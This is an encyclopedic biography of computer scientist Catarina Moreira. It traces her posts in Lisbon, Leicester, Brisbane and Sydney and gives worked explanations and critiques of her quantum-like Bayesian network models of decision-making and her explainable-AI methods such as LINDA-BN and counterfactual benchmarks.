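# The career and research of Catarina Moreira, from Lisbon to Sydney

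## Education and academic posts, from Lisbon to Sydney

Catarina Moreira, who also publishes as Catarina Pinto Moreira, is a Portuguese computer scientist at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS). She studied in Lisbon and held posts in Leicester and Brisbane before moving to Sydney. Her first papers were mostly about programs that rank academic experts. She then built models of human decisions that use the mathematics of quantum theory, and later worked on methods for explaining the predictions of machine-learning systems, on medical imaging and on education policy. In much of this work she uses Bayesian networks, a kind of diagram for calculating with probabilities.

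As of December 2026, the latest firm evidence of Moreira's post is a paper she and five co-authors released in July 2025, *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (He, Stevens and colleagues, 2025). The paper, about inputs designed to make machine-learning models err, lists her at the UTS Data Science Institute, with a second affiliation in Lisbon at the research institute INESC-ID and Instituto Superior Técnico, the engineering school where she trained.

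Her rank at UTS is less certain. A machine-written online profile calls her an associate professor there, but it also wrongly gives her a career at Stanford, so it is weak evidence. Queensland University of Technology, where she worked previously, lists her as an adjunct associate professor on her staff page, *Catarina Pinto Moreira*. Universities usually give adjunct titles to people who work elsewhere but keep a link with them, and the profile may have attached this title to the wrong university. Several other researchers share her name. Her ORCID, a permanent number that identifies one researcher, is 0000-0002-8826-5163.

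### Studies in Lisbon

Moreira planned to study pharmacy, but when she applied to university she chose computer science and engineering degrees instead, although she had never heard of the subject, she told University of Technology Sydney (2024) for a staff profile. Instituto Superior Técnico accepted her, and she was one of only four women in her first year. She stayed for a master's degree in information systems and AI, and her results led her to choose a doctorate over a career in industry.

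Sources differ on the field of her degrees. A news item from Instituto Superior Técnico describes her as a graduate in electrical and computer engineering. Her page at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) lists a doctorate in information systems and computer engineering, and her own biography on that page gives the same field as her background. The QUT version is very probably right, because it fits both her master's degree and the page she kept as a student, *Catarina Moreira*, which gave her background as computer science with a specialisation in enterprise information systems and AI.

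Her first two papers appeared in 2011. One, for a conference on virtual agents, was about software that interprets ordinary language. The other began a series on expert search, where a program must rank researchers by their knowledge of a given topic. The bibliographic entry *Catarina Moreira* lists four papers in the series, and their titles suggest three approaches to the problem.

*Learning to Rank for Expert Search in Digital Libraries of Academic Publications* (2011) and *Learning to rank academic experts in the DBLP dataset* (2015) belong to a branch of machine learning in which a program fits a scoring rule to examples that are already in the right order. DBLP is a large online bibliography of computer science. *Finding academic experts on a multisensor approach using Shannon's entropy* (2013) uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. Entropy is highest when every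 possibility is equally likely and zero when one is certain, so it offers a way to judge how conclusive a piece of evidence is. *Using Rank Aggregation for Expert Search in Academic Digital Libraries* (2015) is about combining several rankings into one, much as an election combines ballots.

Moreira also used ordinary Bayesian networks in *An Experiment on Using Bayesian Networks for Process Mining* (2015), while she was developing quantum-like ones. Process mining reconstructs how an organisation works from its computer logs.

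Andreas Wichert supervised Moreira's doctorate at Técnico's Taguspark campus, outside Lisbon, on a quantum-like Bayesian network for human decisions that break the rules of classical probability. During the doctorate, Moreira was a visiting student at the University of Leicester's School of Business, under Emmanuel Haven and Sandro Sozzo. The visit was probably in 2016 or 2017, since Moreira mentions it alongside a job as a teaching assistant in artificial intelligence at Técnico, which QUT's page dates to those years.

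She defended the thesis in December 2017. By her own account at Queensland University of Technology, she passed "with Honours and Distinction", while her UTS profile lists the result as "summa cum laude". Both are most likely translations of the Portuguese *distinção e louvor* (distinction and praise). Her wording is closer to the Portuguese, and the Latin makes clear to foreign readers that the grade was the highest available.

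### Leicester, Brisbane and Sydney

Leicester offered her a tenured position in 2017, the year she defended her thesis on quantum probability, and she stayed until 2019. Although she was a computer scientist, the post was in the business school, where she taught financial management, two courses on pricing derivatives, and one on futures and forwards. She also kept working with her former hosts. In 2018 Moreira, Haven, Sozzo and Wichert published a process-mining study of real loan applications, which dealt with drawing inferences from incomplete logs.

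Peter Bruza then invited her to join his team at QUT in Brisbane. Bruza works on quantum cognition, which describes human judgement using the probability rules of quantum theory, so the invitation followed directly from her thesis. Moreira found the choice hard because Australia was a full day's travel away, while anywhere in the European Union had felt close to home. She went in 2019 as a lecturer in information systems and taught data analytics and research methods.

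In Brisbane, Moreira's interests shifted toward explanation and interpretability, and her doctoral supervision reflected this. Queensland University of Technology (QUT) lists four projects that she supervised, all concerned with these topics and none with a title that mentions quantum. She was principal supervisor of one, on interpretable models that combine several kinds of data, and associate supervisor of three on predictive process analytics, which forecasts how a business process under way will turn out. Chun Ouyang, a QUT colleague, co-supervised all four and was still writing papers with her in 2025. Moreira also co-founded the university's Explainable Analytics for Machine Intelligence (XAMI) Lab. In 2020 the journal *BMC Bioinformatics* made her an associate editor for machine learning, a role that involved managing the peer review of papers that apply such methods to biological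 data.

By December 2023 she had moved to UTS. Her speaker's biography for SIGGRAPH Asia, *Catarina Moreira*, lists her as a lead research scientist at the Human Technology Institute (HTI), and the computer-graphics conference dates the course she taught there to 12 December 2023. She moved because she wanted to learn the mathematics of causality. In explainable AI, she told UTS, "I felt that I was hitting a wall". At HTI she led the research for Thrive, a programme on school attendance, and in her own time she was co-chair of a UNESCO chair in AI and extended reality. She was still at HTI in June 2024, so she must have moved to the Data Science Institute in the year or so after that.

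SIGGRAPH Asia's biography credits Moreira with more than 45 publications and 1,286 citations in 2023, while the bibliographic entry lists at least 68 papers for 2011 to 2025. The larger figure includes both preprints and the journal articles that grew out of them. For example, SelfReDepth, a system for repairing depth-sensor images, appears twice in 2024.

### Awards

| Year | Award or grant | Institution |
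|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | Excellence Result in Teaching Award, for artificial intelligence | Instituto Superior Técnico |
| 2018 | Dean's Award for Excellence in Teaching | University of Leicester |
| 2020 | Excellence Award for publications by an early or mid-career researcher | QUT Centre for Data Science |
| 2021 | Women in Research grant, $10,000, to study persuasive AI techniques in explainable AI | QUT |
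| 2021 | First Byte grant, $10,000, to study causality in explainable AI | QUT Centre for Data Science |
| 2021 | Finalist, Rising Star in Technology | Women in Technology |
| 2024 | Women in AI Award, Quantum Artificial Intelligence | Women in AI |

In 2021, Moreira was one of three finalists in Queensland for a Women in Technology award. Her SIGGRAPH Asia biography lists her as the winner, but her own entry on the QUT page lists her as a finalist, and she would have no reason to understate her own prize.

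The 2024 award recognised her work on quantum Bayesian networks, several years after she had shifted most of her effort to other work. The ceremony took place at the Museum of Contemporary Art in Sydney on 28 June, according to Técnico's news item, which doesn't give the year. The year comes from Campbell (2024), *Sarah Erfani Women in AI Awards 2024*, a report dated 4 July 2024 on another winner from a 28 June ceremony. Women in AI is a non-profit founded in 2016, and these prizes cover the Asia-Pacific region.

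### Bayesian networks and the law of total probability

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each variable given the ones that point to it. The arrows must form a directed acyclic graph (DAG), meaning that no path of arrows leads back to its start. The arithmetic works for any set of arrows that correctly describes which variables depend on which, though people often read an arrow as "causes", and designers often mean it that way.

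In an example with invented numbers, the network has two variables, an illness and a shadow on an X-ray, and one arrow from the illness to the shadow. One patient in ten is ill, so the illness table contains the probability 0.1. The shadow table needs two probabilities, 0.8 that an ill patient shows a shadow and 0.2 that a well patient does.

How likely is a shadow in a patient who has just walked in? The law of total probability answers this. The chance of an event is the average of its chances in each possible case, weighted by how likely each case is:

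$$P(\text{shadow}) = P(\text{shadow} \mid \text{ill})\,P(\text{ill}) + P(\text{shadow} \mid \text{well})\,P(\text{well})$$

$$P(\text{shadow}) = 0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.26$$

The vertical bar means "given that". The result is a weighted average, so it always lies between 0.2 and 0.8, whatever share of the patients is ill. Moreira's doctorate concerns human choices that violate this limit.

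A doctor wants to reason the other way, from the shadow back to the illness. Bayes' rule does this by dividing the probability of illness and shadow together by the total probability of a shadow:

$$P(\text{ill} \mid \text{shadow}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.26} \approx 0.31$$

Counting whole patients makes the result easier to believe. Out of 1,000 patients, 100 are ill, and 80 of them show a shadow. Of the 900 who are well, 180 also show one. So 80 of the 260 patients with a shadow are ill. A shadow raises the chance of illness from 0.1 to 0.31, but the patient is still more likely to be well.

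The same invented network can include a third variable, a cough, with an arrow from the illness. In this example, the probability of a cough is 0.7 for ill patients and 0.3 for well ones. The absence of an arrow between cough and shadow means that once the doctor knows whether the patient is ill, the cough gives no further information about the X-ray. The probabilities of the two signs therefore multiply within each group. Of the 80 ill patients with a shadow, 56 also cough, and of the 180 well patients with a shadow, 54 do. A patient with both signs is ill with probability 56/110, or about 0.51.

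The same multiplication works for a network of any size. The probability of a complete set of values is the product of one entry from each table:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i)$$

where the parents of a variable are the ones with arrows pointing to it. The saving is large even for small problems. A standard teaching example, the *Asia* network, represents a simplified diagnosis of respiratory disease with eight variables and eight arrows; *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd* (2026) uses it as a test case. If each variable is a plain yes or no, a full list of the probabilities of every combination takes 255 separate numbers. The network takes 18, because a variable with no arrows into it needs one number, a variable with one arrow needs two, and a variable with two arrows needs four.

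All of this assumes that the arrows are right. Specialists in the subject can draw them from what they know, or an algorithm can try to infer from data which variables may influence others, a task called causal discovery.

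## Quantum-like models of human decisions, 2013 to 2020

Moreira's doctoral research, funded by a grant from 2013, started from experiments in which groups of people break the law of total probability. They also seem to break the sure-thing principle, a rule of rational choice that the statistician Leonard Savage set out in 1954. Under this principle, someone who prefers A to B whether or not X is true should also prefer A to B without knowing whether X is true.

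### The sure-thing principle and its violations

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect, and each scores more by defecting whatever the other does. In 1992, Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky ran a version in which players sometimes learned the other's move before choosing. The defection rate was 97% when players knew the other had defected, 84% when they knew the other had cooperated, and only 63% when they didn't know the other's move.

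Tversky and Shafir reported a similar pattern that year for a bet with an equal chance of winning $200 or losing $100. They asked people to imagine having already played once and offered them a second round. 69% accepted after a win and 58% after a loss, but only 37% accepted when they did not know the first result.

The game is stronger evidence against the principle than the bet is. If 97% of players would defect in one case and 84% in the other, at least 81% would defect in both, and the principle requires all of those players to defect when they don't know which case they are in. Only 63% did, so some players broke the principle. The same calculation for the bet gives a minimum of 27%, which is below the observed 37%, so on the percentages alone everyone could have obeyed the principle.

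Later results were also mixed. Moreira and Wichert (2016) collected several in *Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks for Modeling Decision Making*. Busemeyer and colleagues (2006) found the pattern in the prisoner's dilemma, as did Hristova and Grinberg (2008), though in their experiment it was small. Li and Taplin (2002) found it in four of seven games. For the bet, Lambdin and Burdsal (2007) found a slight effect and Kühberger and colleagues (2001) found none.

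A classical Bayesian network for the game has two variables, the other player's move and one's own, with an arrow from the first to the second. Shafir and Tversky's data on informed players set the two conditional probabilities of defecting at 0.97 and 0.84, so the only number left to choose is the probability that the other player defects. By the law of total probability, the prediction for uninformed players is a weighted average of these two values. It is 0.905 at even odds and cannot fall below 0.84, but the observed rate was 0.63.

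### From probabilities to amplitudes

Quantum theory derives probabilities from complex numbers called amplitudes. An amplitude can be pictured as an arrow whose squared length is a probability. To combine two routes to the same event, one adds their arrows and squares the length of the result. The arrows reinforce each other if they point the same way and cancel if they point opposite ways.

A player can arrive at defection by two routes, one where the other player defects and one where the other cooperates. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of the two routes, the classical answer is $p_1 + p_2$. Moreira and Wichert give each route an amplitude of length $\sqrt{p}$ and obtain

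$$P(\text{defect}) = \alpha\left[\,p_1 + p_2 + 2\sqrt{p_1 p_2}\,\cos\theta\,\right]$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two arrows. The last part is the interference term. It lowers the result when the cosine is negative and raises it when the cosine is positive. Because the totals for defecting and cooperating no longer add up to 1, the factor $\alpha$ rescales them so that they do. At a right angle the cosine is zero and the classical formula returns. It also returns when the player knows the other's move, because then only one route is open and nothing can interfere with it. This is a quantum-like model, so it borrows the arithmetic without claiming that the brain is a quantum device.

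In 1995, Robert Tucci proposed putting amplitudes into a Bayesian network, but he had no method for choosing the angles. Moreira and Wichert first used the idea for human choices in *Interference Effects in Quantum Belief Networks* (2014). They built a network that could accommodate the results of the two-stage bet, then extended the method to two textbook networks, one about a burglar alarm and one about lung cancer.

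The missing angles became a serious problem in larger networks. With $N$ yes-or-no variables, the formula produces $2^N$ values of $\theta$. The *Asia* network has eight variables, which means 256 angles in addition to its 18 ordinary probabilities. Without a way to set the angles, the network gives only a range of possible answers.

An early solution drew on Carl Jung's principle of synchronicity, the idea that meaning can connect events that do not cause one another. In *The Relation Between Acausality and Interference in Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks*, Moreira and Wichert (2015) looked for such links in the burglar-alarm network. They paired earthquakes with burglaries, reasoning that disasters cause panic and raise crime. They also paired the two neighbours who might telephone, since both are people. They then used these links to help set the angles. Two researchers working separately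 seem unlikely to choose the same pairs.

### The similarity heuristic

The 2016 paper used geometry instead of Jung's ideas. Its similarity heuristic calculates $\theta$ from the probabilities already in the network. The paper's example uses averages over five sets of prisoner's dilemma results, in which 87% of players defected when they knew the other had defected, 74% when they knew the other had cooperated, and 64% when they didn't know the other's choice.

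At even odds, the two routes to defection have probabilities 0.435 and 0.370, which add up to the classical prediction of 0.805. The two routes to cooperation have 0.065 and 0.130. The heuristic treats each pair as the coordinates of a point and draws a triangle between the two points and the origin. In this triangle the angle at the origin, $\theta_C$, is 0.4023 radians. The angle at the cooperation point, $\theta_A$, is 2.6102, and the angle at the defection point, $\theta_B$, is 0.1294. A ratio then decides which of three rules applies:

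$$\phi = \frac{\theta_C - \theta_B}{\theta_A}, \qquad
\theta = \begin{cases} \pi & \text{if } \phi < 0 \\ \pi - \theta_C & \text{if } 0 \le \phi \le 0.2 \\ \pi - \theta_C/2 & \text{if } \phi > 0.2 \end{cases}$$

Here $\phi$ is about 0.10, so the middle rule applies and $\theta = \pi - 0.4023 = 2.7393$. The cosine of that angle is about −0.92, and the formula gives

$$\text{defect: } 0.805 - 0.7383 = 0.0667 \qquad \text{cooperate: } 0.195 - 0.1692 = 0.0258$$

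Rescaling these gives a prediction of 0.0667/0.0925, or 0.72. The observed figure was 0.64, so the model's prediction is about 13% too high, and the classical one is 26% too high.

Nearly all of the original probability cancels in this calculation, leaving the prediction as a ratio of two small remainders, so a slight change in the angle changes the prediction considerably. In one of Li and Taplin's games, the heuristic's angle differed from the ideal one by only 0.0322 radians, yet the prediction was 11% off. This sensitivity comes from the formula and would be there whatever people did, but Moreira and Wichert compare it to deterministic chaos and take it as a sign of how hard human decisions are to predict.

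### Does the model predict?

Moreira and Wichert present the heuristic as predictive, in contrast to earlier quantum models, whose angles could be set only once the outcome of an experiment was known. It is predictive in the narrow sense that it does not use the uninformed result of the experiment at hand. But they chose its thresholds by looking at experiments on the same two games, and they built in the direction of the effect by keeping $\theta$ close to $\pi$, where the cosine is most negative.

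The heuristic's predictions depend heavily on its thresholds. For Shafir and Tversky's game, $\phi$ is about 0.25, just above the cut-off of 0.2, so the heuristic halves $\theta_C$ and predicts 0.64, compared with the observed 0.63. With a cut-off of 0.3, the same formula would have given 0.83. Because this experiment helped to shape the heuristic, the close match is weak evidence that it would work on a new one.

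Rachel Croson's 1999 experiments come closest to an outside test. Her participants never learned the other player's move. Some guessed it before choosing, and others simply chose. No value of $\theta$ reproduces her results. The 2016 paper attaches its error figures to the wrong games, but its probabilities allow a recalculation:

| Croson's data | Observed | Closest value that any θ allows | Error |
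|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 0.225 | 0.412 | 83% |
| Game 2 | 0.375 | 0.439 | 17% |
| Average | 0.300 | 0.495 | 65% |

In Game 1 the heuristic chose a worse angle and predicted 0.59. The observed rate of 0.225 was within the classical range, because it lies between the two rates for those who guessed, 0.17 and 0.68. A classical network could match it exactly without assuming even odds.

Moreira and Wichert anticipate the complaint that they fitted one free number to one remaining data point. They reply that the method is a statistical way of estimating interference and has no free parameter to fit, and that any heuristic will sometimes fail. They tested it only on small problems because they could find no data on violations in larger ones. They point out that Vyacheslav Yukalov and Didier Sornette also studied existing experiments to arrive at a rival rule, the interference quarter law, which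 subtracts 0.25 from the classical prediction in these games. Moreira and Wichert argue that the correction should vary because each decision is different.

In their comparison, the heuristic's average error over seven sets of results was 6.3%, against 16.5% for the fixed rule. However, the table's prediction of 0.4085 for Lambdin and Burdsal's bet is wrong, since the text correctly gives 0.4593 as the lowest value the model can reach. Correcting it raises the heuristic's average error to about 8%, still about half that of the fixed rule.

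The paper does not give the errors of the plain classical formula, which are a more useful baseline. The classical formula does badly on the seven sets, with an average error of 32%, but on Li and Taplin's seven separate games its error is 11%, compared with 6% for the heuristic and 24% for the fixed rule. The heuristic therefore improves on classical probability, but by much less where the violations are small or absent.

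*Quantum Structures in Cognitive and Social Science*, the editorial for the special issue that included *Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks for Modeling Decision Making*, described the paper's model as in good agreement with the data. This assessment was not quite independent, since Sandro Sozzo, who edited the paper for the journal, was later one of Moreira's hosts in Leicester and a co-author.

Later papers set the interference term in other ways. In *Exploring the relations between Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks and decision-making tasks*, Moreira and Wichert calculated it from the contents of images in a study of decisions about faces. *Uncertainty measurement with belief entropy on interference effect in Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks* (2017) kept their network and based the term on a measure of uncertainty.

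### Comparisons with classical models

In 2017 Moreira and Wichert questioned a related group of quantum models in a paper titled *Are Quantum Models for Order Effects Quantum?* People's answers to two survey questions often depend on which comes first. Quantum models represent a person's state of mind as an arrow and each answer as a direction, and answering a question projects the arrow onto one of those directions. Changing the order of two projections changes the result, which reproduces the effect. Moreira and Wichert found that a projection model with ordinary real numbers gave the same results, because interference played no part in the calculation. The models reproduced the effect through the geometry of projection, which is not specific to quantum theory.

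A year later, they asked a similar question about their own networks. A classical network can reproduce the puzzling choices if it has extra variables, such as a hidden one for something the experimenter did not measure. Wichert and Moreira (2018) compared the two approaches in *Are quantum-like Bayesian networks more powerful than classical Bayesian networks?* They concluded that the classical network needs more variables, and so more parameters, to reproduce the same results.

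Classical probability can also describe these choices, so the argument for quantum rules is that they need fewer parameters. For the prisoner's dilemma alone, this advantage is hard to see. A classical model could add a third table entry for players who do not know the other player's move, which takes one extra parameter, the same number as a fitted $\theta$. Any real advantage has to come from a rule that sets the angles in advance, and from larger problems.

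The loan study with Haven and Sozzo attempted such a problem. In its preprint version, *The Dutch's Real World Financial Institute* (2017), the researchers trained networks on a log of loan applications with 70% of the data missing, and compared the answers with those of a classical network trained on the full log. The average error was 8.35% with quantum-like inference and 23.82% with classical inference. This large difference concerns gaps in records and gives no evidence about how people decide. A method designed for missing data would also have been a stronger baseline than a plain classical network.

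### Balanced networks

Wichert, Moreira and Bruza (2020) revised the 2016 formula in *Balanced Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks*, after Moreira had joined Peter Bruza's group in Brisbane. They objected to the rescaling factor $\alpha$, arguing that it has no clear meaning when it acts on interference terms and makes the predictions extremely sensitive to the angle.

Their replacement, the law of balance, gives each action its own angle and requires the two interference terms to cancel. Any probability taken from defection is added to cooperation, so the probabilities add up to 1 without rescaling. Another rule, the law of maximum uncertainty, picks one value from the range the angles allow. If the ranges for the two actions do not overlap, it takes the values closest to fifty-fifty. If they overlap, it roughly swaps the two classical probabilities. For Tversky and Shafir's bet, where the classical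 chance of playing again is 0.635, the swap gives 0.36, and the observed figure was 0.37.

The table compares the four methods on the probability of defecting or playing again when people do not know the first outcome. It includes the correction for Lambdin and Burdsal.

| Experiment | Observed | Classical | Fixed rule | 2016 heuristic | Balanced, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafir and Tversky, game | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
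| Li and Taplin, game (average) | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Busemeyer and colleagues, game | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Hristova and Grinberg, game | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Tversky and Shafir, bet | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Kühberger and colleagues, bet | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Lambdin and Burdsal, bet | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
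| Average error | | 32% | 17% | 8% | 14% |

Wichert and colleagues call the 2016 heuristic "slightly better" than the new rule, which understates the gap. They are right that the comparison is uneven, since the heuristic's thresholds came from this kind of data and the new rule has no thresholds. But the balanced model fails on Shafir and Tversky's game, the experiment that started this line of work. Cooperation has so little probability in that game that the model can shift very little to it from defection, and no angle can bring the prediction below 0.84.

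The authors also found that interference weakens as networks grow. In the burglar-alarm network with its usual probabilities, interference changed a result of 0.9 by less than 0.00001. They claim only that quantum cognition is one promising approach among others. A companion framework, *QuLBIT* (2020), treats classical reasoning as the special case in which there is no interference, so one model covers both classical and quantum-like reasoning.

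### Influence diagrams and payoffs

Influence diagrams can help explain why someone would choose to cooperate, which a probability of defecting alone does not. An influence diagram extends a Bayesian network with a decision and a utility, or payoff, for each outcome, and selects the action with the highest expected utility. Moreira and Wichert (2018) added interference to this calculation in *Introducing Quantum-Like Influence Diagrams for Violations of the Sure Thing Principle*.

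In Shafir and Tversky's game, a defector scored 85 points if the other player cooperated and 30 if the other defected. A cooperator scored 75 and 25. At even odds defecting is worth 57.5 points on average and cooperating 50, so an ordinary influence diagram recommends defecting. The quantum-like version calculates the value of each action as

$$p_1 U_1 + p_2 U_2 + (\text{interference}) \times U_1 U_2$$

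where $U_1$ and $U_2$ are the payoffs of that action in the two cases. The researchers used the angle that reproduces the observed 63%, so this was a fit and not a prediction. For one type of player the value of defecting fell from 50.25 to −2,129.94 and that of cooperating from 43.63 to −1,559.46. Cooperation came out ahead. The same reversal occurred in all of Li and Taplin's games except one, where the fitted angle left no interference.

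The reversal comes more from the last term than from anything about the players. That term multiplies two payoffs together, and the product is larger for defecting (30 × 85) than for cooperating (25 × 75) because defecting has the higher payoff in both cases. Strongly negative interference therefore reduces the value of defecting more. The result also depends on the unit of measurement. Counting the same payoffs in hundreds of points gives defecting the higher value again, whereas in standard expected utility a change of unit never alters the choice.

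Moreira, Tiwari and colleagues, including Bruza and Wichert, first published the idea in a journal in 2020. Their paper, *Quantum-like influence diagrams for decision-making*, presented a fuller framework. By then Moreira was also using ordinary Bayesian networks to explain machine-learning models.

### A criticism of quantum cognition

*Quantum models for psychological measurements: an unsolved problem* (2014), by Andrei Khrennikov, Irina Basieva, Ehtibar Dzhafarov and Jerome Busemeyer, raised a well-known objection to the wider field. The four worked independently of Moreira, and Khrennikov and Busemeyer are leading advocates of quantum models. People who answer one question, then another, then the first again usually repeat their first answer, yet the order of two questions often changes the answers. Standard quantum measurement can produce either behaviour, but not both for the same pair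 of questions. If order matters, the second question disturbs the person's state of mind, so their answer to the first should sometimes change when it is asked again.

Masanao Ozawa and Khrennikov replied in 2020 with a more general theory of measurement, quantum instruments, and built a model that shows both effects. The theory leaves more freedom in building models, because it allows many ways for an answer to change the state of mind, and researchers must use data to choose among them. The original objection does not apply to Moreira's networks, because they do not represent repeated questions, but the freedom to choose their angles creates the same difficulty.

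## Explaining the predictions of machine-learning models, 2019 to 2025

At QUT, Moreira turned from quantum-like networks that reproduced human choices to networks that reproduced the outputs of black-box models, whose inner workings do not show a person why they gave an answer. A programmer can print every number inside a neural network and still be unable to tell a patient or loan applicant why it classified them as it did. Methods that try to supply such reasons are called explainable AI.

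### The XAMI Lab

Much of this work came from the XAMI Lab. In its profile of Moreira, UTS credits her in one passage with founding the lab and in another with co-founding it, supported by an unnamed female academic. On QUT's page *Associate Professor Chun Ouyang*, Ouyang calls herself the lab's "co-founder and leader". The two women probably founded it together, with Ouyang as its leader.

Many of the lab's studies concern business processes such as loan applications because process mining is one of Ouyang's specialities. In a description for prospective research students, QUT justifies the work by citing the European Union's data protection regulation, in force since 2018, which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. It also cites the AI ethics framework that the Australian government set up in November 2019.

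### LINDA-BN

LINDA-BN, short for Local Interpretation-Driven Abstract Bayesian Network, explains one prediction at a time and needs nothing from the black-box model except its outputs. It first appeared in a 2020 preprint by Moreira, Chou and colleagues, *An Interpretable Probabilistic Approach for Demystifying Black-box Predictive Models*, which *Decision Support Systems* published in 2021. One of the models they tested it on was a neural network that predicts diabetes from eight measurements, including age, body mass index and number of pregnancies.

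To explain the prediction for one woman, LINDA-BN makes 300 copies of her record. In each copy, it shifts every measurement, all of which are on a scale from 0 to 1, by a random amount of up to 0.1 in either direction. The black-box model then classifies each copy. Nearly all the copies should get the same class as the original if the woman's case is clear-cut, but the results should be mixed if her record is close to the model's dividing line between the two classes.

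The program next sorts each measurement into four bands and learns a Bayesian network from the 300 records and their answers. It changes the network one arrow at a time and keeps the changes that improve a score. Moreira and her co-authors describe a standard one:

$$\text{score} = \log L - \frac{\log n}{2}\,k$$

Here $L$ is the probability that the network gives to the data, $n$ is the number of records and $k$ is the number of separate probabilities in the tables. With 300 records, each extra probability adds a penalty of about 2.9 points, so an arrow stays in the network only if it improves the fit by more than that.

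The program shows the whole network if it has ten variables or fewer. In larger networks, it shows only the prediction's Markov blanket, which consists of the variables with arrows into the prediction, the variables the prediction has arrows to, and any other variables with arrows into those. Someone who knows the values of these variables can learn nothing more about the prediction from the rest of the network.

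The reader then looks at the arrows and at the share of copies that got each answer. Four rules turn these into a verdict:

| What the network shows | Verdict on the prediction |
|---|---|
| Arrows run from the features to the prediction, and almost all copies get the original answer | High confidence |
| No arrow connects any feature to the prediction | Unreliable |
| Most copies get the opposite answer | Contrast effect, so check the features |
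| The original answer leads, but not by much | Uncertain, so check the features |

In one example, the black box correctly classified a breast cancer case with 30 features as positive. The full network was too complex to read. The Markov blanket of the diagnosis contained six features, all with arrows into the diagnosis, and the copies supported the diagnosis with full confidence, so the first rule applied.

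The verdict is reasonable, but the choice of those six features is hard to justify. If every copy got the same answer, there is no way to tell from the data which features matter. Even if a few copies differed, six features with four bands each have 4,096 combinations, and the default sample has only 300 records. LINDA-BN also shifts each feature independently, so an arrow between two features is not evidence that they are associated in real patients.

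The warnings are more useful than the arrows, though they miss most errors. Moreira and her colleagues report that the two warnings, contrast effects and uncertain verdicts, mostly coincide with wrong predictions. Their percentages for the diabetes model, which was 73.8% accurate, correspond to 374 people in the training data. LINDA-BN raised one of these warnings for 55 people, and 22 of those predictions (40%) were wrong. It gave the other 319 a high-confidence verdict, and 68 of those predictions (21%) were wrong. Predictions with a warning were about twice as likely to be wrong, but three-quarters of the errors came with a high-confidence verdict. Results on the smaller test set were no better, with 57% of the false alarms and 86% of the missed diabetes cases counted as high confidence.

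The verdicts also depend on how far the program shifts the features. With very small shifts, 92% of the diabetes cases fell under the high-confidence rule. With shifts of half the scale, almost 80% were uncertain. The researchers chose a shift of 0.1 because it gave many confident verdicts while still flagging some possible errors. This is a sensible compromise, but it gives no independent reason to believe the confidence levels.

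The researchers compared LINDA-BN with LIME and SHAP, the two best-known explanation methods. Like LINDA-BN, LIME generates nearby cases, but it fits a simple weighted formula to them. SHAP divides a prediction among the features using a rule from game theory for sharing winnings fairly among players. Both methods rank features by importance, and in the cases the researchers show, neither ranking clearly indicated that the prediction was wrong. These few selected cases cannot establish how often LINDA-BN would do better.

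### Counterfactual explanations and causability

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to differ in a case for the model to give another answer. A rejected loan applicant might learn, for example, that the model would have approved the loan if her income had been above $15,000. An influential method by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell finds such a statement by searching for an altered record $x'$ that keeps this quantity small:

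$$\lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + \sum_j \frac{|x_j - x'_j|}{\text{MAD}_j}$$

The first part is small when the model's output $f(x')$ is close to the desired answer $y'$. The second part divides the change in each feature of the original record $x$ by a measure of how much that feature usually varies, then adds up the results. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

Moreira reviewed such methods with Yu-Liang Chou, Peter Bruza, Ouyang and Joaquim Jorge in *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Chou, Moreira and colleagues, 2021), which appeared in the journal *Information Fusion* in 2022. They searched three databases for papers on AI that mentioned explanation or interpretability together with causes or counterfactuals, and had 5,545 records after cleaning. A program grouped these into four topics by the words they shared. The team kept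 two of the topics, about 3,900 records, and selected 240 of those by hand.

Some of the review's figures are unreliable. The number of Scopus records rises from 116 to 709 after duplicates are removed, which is impossible. The text gives the number of algorithms as 26 in one place and 18 in another, while the table lists 25. These errors do not affect the main finding, because the table marks only one algorithm as causal.

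Andreas Holzinger and colleagues coined the term "causability" for the extent to which an explanation gives a human expert a specified level of causal understanding, effectively, efficiently and to the expert's satisfaction, in a particular setting. The definition resembles the usual definition of software usability. Because causability depends on what a person understands, nobody can establish it by inspecting an algorithm alone.

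The review's central claim is that nearly all counterfactual methods lack a formal theory of causation, such as Judea Pearl's, and so present correlations as if they were causes. The exception is Recourse, which uses a causal model of how features affect one another. It can work when researchers know only part of that model, and in tests on synthetic data it did so more reliably than competing methods. Chou and his co-authors say that their own group's method, LINDA-BN, is not causal either.

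This criticism is sound for advice but weaker for descriptions of the model. If a program changes the income in a loan record and the model's answer changes, income made the difference to the model. The problem arises when the applicant acts on the result. The review gives the example of an unskilled applicant who is told to double her salary, which she probably cannot do without first gaining skills. Those skills might also change other parts of her record, and a method with no causal model ignores this. This lack of causal methods later drew Moreira to UTS.

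### The counterfactual benchmark

Moreira then compared four counterfactual algorithms directly. Moreira, Chou and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Counterfactual Algorithms for XAI*, released a first version in March 2022 and a revised one that September. Besides Wachter's method, they tested three others:

- Growing Spheres looks for the nearest record with a different answer and penalises each extra feature that changes.
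- Prototype steers the search towards typical members of the other class.
- DiCE produces several different counterfactuals for the same case and lets the user lock features that cannot change.

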